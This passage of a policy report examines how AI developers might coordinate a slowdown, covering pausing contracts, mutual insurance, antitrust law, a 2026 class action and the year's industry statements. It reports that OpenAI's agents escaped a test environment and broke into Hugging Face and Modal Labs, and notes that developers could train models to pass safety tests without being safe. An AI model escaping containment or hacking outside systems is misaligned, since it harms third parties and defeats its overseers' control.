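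Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests, tells the other developers about failures and decides when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett consider this the best compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They want the law to require pausing eventually, though legislation takes time and companies might lobby to weaken it.

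A contract deters cheating only if the penalty exceeds the gain. In the two-developer example at the start, a developer gained 10 by releasing early while its rival waited, so any penalty above 10 would have been enough. A company that expected to dominate its market might pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, or having cloud providers cut off computing power during a pause.

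They do not define how dangerous a model must be to fail, or which other models count as similar. Both definitions matter a great deal when one failure stops a whole industry. If five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly failing a harmless model, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year is 33 per cent.

Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that a company lagging behind might trigger one to catch up. The leader would have to stop its own work too, so it would benefit most if it had a popular product to sell during the pause. Open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers would make triggering a pause dishonestly riskier.

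Developers could also train models to pass the tests without making them safe, or test one version and release another. Outside evaluators, for example, tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. If researchers kept improving their algorithms during a pause, capabilities could jump when it ended. Developers whose own models passed will also want to resume before the one whose model failed, and if each decides alone, the least patient company will determine when the pause ends.

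Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the benefits. In 2023 they also thought pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully. That is plausible for one short pause, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up. By that estimate, six two-month pauses could use up the lead.

### Developers that insure one another

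A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. If frontier developers formed one to cover catastrophes, each would have a reason to inspect the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours a specialised insurer of this kind for a few major developers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

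Insurance can also make companies careless because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing claims from those that break the policy's conditions. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

If a mutual compensates outsiders up to some limit, how high that limit must be to deter early release depends on how the mutual charges its members. In the two-developer example, early release leaves a developer 10 better off than waiting, but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that costs outsiders 3,000. If the mutual charges each developer for the risk that developer adds, early release stops being worthwhile once the limit exceeds 200, because 5 per cent of 200 is 10. If the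 two members instead split every loss equally, each pays for only half of the risk it adds, so the limit has to exceed 400. With ten members splitting losses equally, it would have to exceed 2,000.

The usual precedent is nuclear power. In 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that pays for damage to its members' plants and for replacement electricity during long shutdowns. After a large loss, it can demand extra premiums from all its members, so each has a financial stake in how well the others run their plants. The utilities had also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. The insurer requires its members to belong to the institute, and a poor grade can raise a plant's premium.

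Nuclear safety improved in the following decades, but federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so the insurer was not solely responsible for the improvement. The comparison with AI also fails in several ways. The mutual mainly covers its members' own losses, while a separate scheme under federal law handles harm to the public, which is the main problem for AI. Frontier developers that opened their facilities to inspectors would also be showing their secrets to companies that could take their customers, a risk most of the utilities did not face in 1980 because they had regional monopolies.

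There are also too few developers to spread the risk well. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a single flaw could produce many claims at once. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling about every four months, which makes past claims a poor guide to next year's. Like capital posted before release, a payout would not help after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

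Trout doesn't expect developers to form such a mutual unless the law requires them to carry insurance. The law would also have to stop a company from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because rivals would then have no reason to inspect that company. For the worst risks, Trout and colleagues suggest adding catastrophe bonds and government support to a mutual.

### Technology in return for restraint

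A developer that is behind has little reason of its own to slow down. A leader could change that by offering to share its technology if the follower agrees not to race.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example, with a hazard of 0.8, can show when such a bargain is possible. A leader that was more than about 0.17 units of capability ahead preferred racing to waiting for its rival. Suppose that it is on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.3, and set its current profit at 1. The model's formulas then give:

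| | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.357 | 0.145 |
| Leader shares its technology and both pace | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| The same, and the follower pays the leader 0.1 | 0.396 | 0.196 |

The leader wouldn't give its technology away, but if the follower pays 0.1 for it, both do better than in a race. The follower has to pay first. Otherwise it could take the technology, refuse to pay and race, which would be worth about 0.265 to it even after the leader responded, compared with 0.196 from honouring the bargain. Once it has paid, racing is worth 0.265 to it and pacing 0.296, so it keeps to the safe speed. This assumes that the leader sees a breach immediately and that the follower can afford to pay in advance. The payment is more than two thirds of the 0.145 that the follower's business would be worth in a race.

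The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons contains a similar exchange, in which countries without such weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The technology they were offered was at least partly distinct from the technology the treaty banned, but an AI developer that received a rival's best methods could use them to race. The leader could instead share only its safety techniques, but those would do less to help the follower catch up.

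OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter doesn't define which projects would qualify or how close they must be. The charter states only that a better-than-even chance of success within two years "might" typically trigger the promise. OpenAI could therefore always find a reason not to act on the promise.

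### Why US law distrusts agreements between rivals

If the only two bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread rises and both earn more without improving their bread. Antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". An agreement to train or release fewer AI models has the same form as the bakers' agreement. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies would have less reason to cut the price of existing ones.

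Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. These normally include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts make exceptions for industries that can't function without some cooperation. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because a league needs common rules, but it still struck the limits down.

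A safety justification may not help even under the rule of reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recounts a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, the Court refused to consider whether it was too dangerous for one profession.

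The benefits of a pause in AI development go largely to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. In the two-developer example, waiting saves outsiders 300 in expected losses, but a court that looked only at the effect on competition would not count this. Felstead thinks there may be some merit in arguing that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A judge might be more lenient with a monitored pause that began only after a failed test.

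The antitrust risk depends on how the arrangement is designed. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing, since a company that acts alone has made no agreement, and none in obeying a law that requires a pause. A direct agreement between developers carries considerable risk. A shared auditor falls in between. Each developer contracts only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another's work. Objective tests that left the auditor no discretion would strengthen the case for judging the arrangement under the rule of reason.

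This puts effective designs at a disadvantage, because the promises, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause hold are also good evidence that the companies have an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a purely voluntary slowdown can last if each company watches its rivals and responds. US courts have generally refused to treat such mutual adjustment as an illegal agreement. But the companies would first need enough trust to start, and the joint announcement that might create this trust could look like a conspiracy.

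*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that a professional body of engineers and researchers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could adopt a standard forbidding its members to build unsafe AI. Courts might then apply the rule of reason, provided that the standard did not directly affect prices or output and corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge safety. The paper does not predict that the standard would survive this review. A rule against building systems that fail certain tests would fit these conditions better than a rule about how fast the industry may advance.

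European law raises the same problem. Alaga and Schuett note that Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and that even discussing plans to pause might violate it.

### Sharing safety findings

Companies face less antitrust risk when they exchange safety findings. If one developer tells another how it stopped a model from helping with cyberattacks, both can still decide what to release and when. Felstead thinks joint testing and incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most of them under the rule of reason.

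The antitrust risk grows when an exchange of information reveals commercial plans. Knowing each other's prices, release dates and product strategies can help rivals compete less, even if they never make an agreement. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason for this limit. A desire to protect trade secrets could explain it equally well.

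This complicates monitoring a slowdown, because the monitoring has to cover unreleased models, which a company's release plans depend on. An independent monitor that kept the details private would reduce the risk from sharing information but would not make the limit itself legal.

Even a company that expects to win in court may stay away. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose that 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a court finds that an agreement made the service 10 per cent less valuable. Their loss would be $240 million a year, and the companies would owe $720 million. (The numbers are illustrative.)

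### Felstead's routes to legal cover

Felstead considers legislation the most durable solution. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project are liable only for actual damages, which would be $240 million in the example. Much safety research could qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Congress could add an exception for pauses that follow a defined safety trigger, as long as the process was transparent, limited in time and open to review.

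Felstead's model for sharing information alone is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute was drafting a similar exemption for companies that share information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The word "assistance" might be read broadly, but the draft doesn't mention agreements to slow down.

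The government could act sooner by issuing guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. Under those guidelines, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members held no more than 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. Neither test would help the leading AI developers, who hold most of their market and have few comparable rivals.

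In 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new antitrust guidance should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted the rule of reason applied to four kinds of AI collaboration, including safety testing and common standards but not agreements to slow development.

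Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan. The department can say that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't reveal its intentions. Felstead suspects that the possibility of the third answer deters companies from asking. Even a favourable answer describes only the department's present intention, and neither a review nor new guidelines would prevent a private lawsuit.

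Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer stronger protection. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that act under them a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for future work, so it is still unclear whether a pause in AI development would qualify.

### The class action of September 2026

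On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

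The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the July appeal in which AI company staff described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

They object that the four companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The case therefore depends on whether four public statements amount to an agreement.

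The timing is consistent with an offer and three acceptances, but also with four executives who separately favoured a slowdown and said so on the day it was in the news. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to allege more than similar behaviour to get past the first stage of an antitrust case. Private messages that set a speed or a date would be much stronger evidence. The July appeal shows why the companies might have wanted an agreement, but it also suggests that they didn't have one then. Its signatories were asking for government help, which the plaintiffs accept is lawful.

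To win damages, the subscribers would also have to prove a loss by showing which improvements would have arrived sooner without the alleged agreement. Anthropic's delay in November doesn't settle this, because Anthropic announced it as its own decision, and a company acting alone doesn't violate the rule against conspiracy.

The companies' earlier remarks could become evidence in the case. Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work. He may have meant work that each company could do separately, but the plaintiffs' lawyers could present his reply as a willingness to go ahead without legal protection.

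None of the four companies had responded to the Associated Press's request for comment by 19 September. News reports record no step after the filing. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* adds only that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California. A judge would still have to approve the nationwide class before the four plaintiffs could represent anyone else.

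### Legal protection and the advantage of incumbents

Supporters of legal protection argue that uncertainty about the law discourages cooperation that would benefit the public and probably be lawful. Opponents fear that the largest AI companies would use an exemption to protect themselves. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies permission to collaborate.

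This worry has an economic basis. During a pause, a company with a popular model keeps selling it without paying to train the next one or fearing that a better product will replace it, while a newcomer with no product earns nothing. An agreement that was good for safety could therefore also be good for incumbents' profits, and a court or regulator would find it hard to tell which had motivated the companies.

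Felstead, who supports protection, also opposes a general exemption. He proposes that a pause have a trigger defined in advance, a time limit and outside review, which would make abuse harder. The Law Reform Institute's draft would let the government ask a court to stop conduct that would have been illegal without the exemption. A scheme could also bar discussion of prices and customers and admit new developers on the same terms as existing ones.

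Some models of racing complicate the objection. In those of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a race with fewer developers is safer, so sheltering incumbents might reduce danger even as it raised prices. In Polborn's game, however, the risk is highest with only two players. The harm that monopolies do to customers is much better established than either result, which is a reason to prefer rules that slow all developers without reducing their number.

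A law requiring every developer to stop at certain danger thresholds would bind newcomers and companies that refused to sign an agreement, and developers would not need an antitrust exemption to obey it. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

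## The calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

The subscribers' lawsuit treats certain public statements as an agreement. Those statements were part of a series of appeals and promises made from July to November 2026, none of which sets a legally binding limit on speed.

| Statement | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
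| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Anthropic, by its own promise | Secrecy: outside evaluators get access to the company | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| Replies by Musk, Altman and Hassabis, 12 September | Nobody | Nothing specific | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies, voluntarily | Safety controls, but not speed or release | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
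| Amodei's plan for a law, 30 November | Companies at or near the frontier, if Congress passes it | Training, release and the use of new models in research | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company | Testers could block training or release |

### The employees' letter

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people who worked at companies building frontier models published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and staff from Google, Meta and several smaller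 companies.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

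The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary, so signing did not require them to give anything up. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. In its statement, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

### Amodei's essay and the same-day replies

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions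 of dollars in damage.

He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are much better subjects, so an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit comes from what researchers learn during the delay, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

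Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
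3. Democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, admitting outside evaluators. Their access will be permanent, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. Admitting evaluators doesn't by itself slow Anthropic down, but it could shorten the time it takes to detect a breach if every developer did the same and let the evaluators report it.

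Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk replied an hour later, writing "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

Berkowitz described this as the day "when industry moguls vowed to limit themselves", which overstates what they wrote. None of the three quoted replies includes a speed, a date or a test of whether its author had kept his word. The replies may have made each company a little more confident that its rivals were willing to slow down, but the promises were too vague for a company to catch a rival breaking one.

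Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The decision was concrete and probably costly, but staying private does not prevent a company from racing its competitors. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Huamani quotes him as saying that strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, instead relies on the companies to police themselves. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence in general, not machines more intelligent than people. Trump ordered the federal government to replace the older term with the new one on the same day, according to the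 White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack systems in ways it did not intend.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
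- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty for now, though it allows for these measures to become law later.

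The Accord does nothing to slow the race in Gan's model, because a company could put all four layers in place and still train new models as fast as it can. In November, Amodei wrote that the Accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but the two overlap only in part. The Accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, while an embedded evaluator would see the company as an employee does and report incidents.

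### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five parts of the proposal:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
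- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above certain capability thresholds, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

The capability thresholds resemble the pacing plan in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that a regulator would enforce them. In the model, firms keep to the plan because they would otherwise face a renewed race.

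The proposed wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, addresses recursive self-improvement. A model that is better at research shortens the time needed to build its successor, which may then shorten the following round even more. Suppose that a company takes six months to build its next model, and that each new model doubles the speed of its research. During a waiting period, the company continues its research with the best older model that the rule allows. Its models would then be ready after the following number of months:

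| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9.25 | 10.5 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11 | 13.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 12 | 15 |

The numbers are illustrative, with 14 days rounded to half a month and 90 days to three months. Without a wait, the fourth model arrives about three weeks after the third, which leaves little time to find a problem with the third before it helps build the fourth. A 90-day wait delays the fourth model by almost four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own delays it by about three weeks.

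Safety and security staff at Anthropic can use a new model during the 14 days, so the rule also gives them a short head start over capability staff. A legal version of the rule with the same exception would extend that head start to two or three months.

The rule would be hard to write and enforce. A company could divide a large advance into several smaller ones, each too small to count as "significantly more capable". Outsiders also can't see which model a company uses for its own research, so enforcement would depend on the evaluators working inside the company.

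### What companies did after the statements

By early December, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies known to have slowed its work in response to its own chief executive's appeal. It had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, paused the general release of new frontier models and moved technical staff to safety work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the release pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised in September.

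OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new products after Amodei's September essay. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant, on the day its president signed the Accord. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced its pause, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

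These dates are weak evidence of how fast the companies have been doing research since September. A model released in November was probably well into development when Amodei published his first essay. If a company had slowed its research that week, its releases might not slow until 2027. Anthropic's delay shows how long the lag can be, because the model it affects had not begun pretraining.

Companies also appear to be using AI more in AI research. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities, according to Constantin. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Both statements may partly describe work done before September. Anthropic's 14-day wait directly restricts this use of AI, but the company announced it only on 30 November. The wait also applies only after Anthropic trains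 a model that advances the frontier.

There is even less evidence on research spending. Gan checked his model against estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power, but those estimates cover periods that ended before July. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety work is a real change in priorities, but it doesn't show whether capability research has also lost computing power.

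The public evidence therefore shows no slowdown across the industry, but it can't rule one out. A company might have quietly delayed a large training run, or released fewer models than it would have without the statements. The dates of training runs and each company's research share, recorded before and after September, would be much better evidence. Embedded evaluators could collect both, but one company's figures wouldn't show whether its rivals had slowed down.

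### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics disagree about whether the calls ask for too much or too little, but several distrust the people making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed the slowdown. Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

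David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, suspected "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. On the night of 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was an attempt at regulatory capture or an election stunt.

Amodei's plan partly answers the charge, because it would exempt companies far from the frontier. But a newcomer that was catching up would face the full set of rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. Anthropic's delay answers Sacks's challenge more directly, at least for Anthropic itself, because the company might lose some of its lead.

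The September essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both a leader that wanted to protect its position and a developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma would like such an arrangement, so Amodei's support for a joint slowdown doesn't show which motive matters more to him. His support for giving testers the power to block Anthropic's own models is somewhat better evidence of concern about safety, although he would give up that control only if Congress acted.

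### China and developers outside the group

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and that if they slowed down any more, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

This is a problem for Amodei's own plan. He hoped for an extra year or two, but Parekh reports him as saying in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Using up their entire lead would provide only the low end of what he wanted. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, which the tighter export controls he also wants might provide. The American companies might get more time if slowing down also left Chinese developers with fewer new ideas to copy, as in Gan's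 model of a rival country.

Opponents of an international agreement argue that neither side could check whether the other was complying. A government might disguise forbidden training as permitted work, for example by tampering with the monitoring of its chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) replies that inspectors could verify compliance without new technology. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to computing records, code and internal messages. The inspectors could also question employees and visit data centres. To find hidden projects, governments would compare the number of chips sold with the number in declared data centres and look for unexplained electricity use.

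The precedent is nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. However, an inspector who reads an AI company's code learns how its models work, while counting warheads reveals little about how to build them. The article answers that both countries can already steal most of these secrets. A government that believed this would have less to lose from inspection, but few governments would willingly give a rival secrets it would otherwise have to steal.

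The proposal deals with verification, and its supporters acknowledge that both governments must also want to slow down. So far Washington has taken a much smaller step, moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline could help the two countries respond to an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either of them builds.

### Commitments that may be too weak

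Other critics think the voluntary measures don't go nearly far enough. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord's internal teams would produce more warnings of this kind. The Accord also requires a board committee to make sure the company fixes problems. That might have helped in OpenAI's case, but no outsider could compel the committee to act.

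Sacks presented the Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". He rejects calls for a complete stop, arguing that authoritarian states would keep building AI and that people would lose its benefits, including new treatments for disease. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

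Amodei's proposed law would address some of the complaints about weakness by giving outsiders the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. On 1 December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly".
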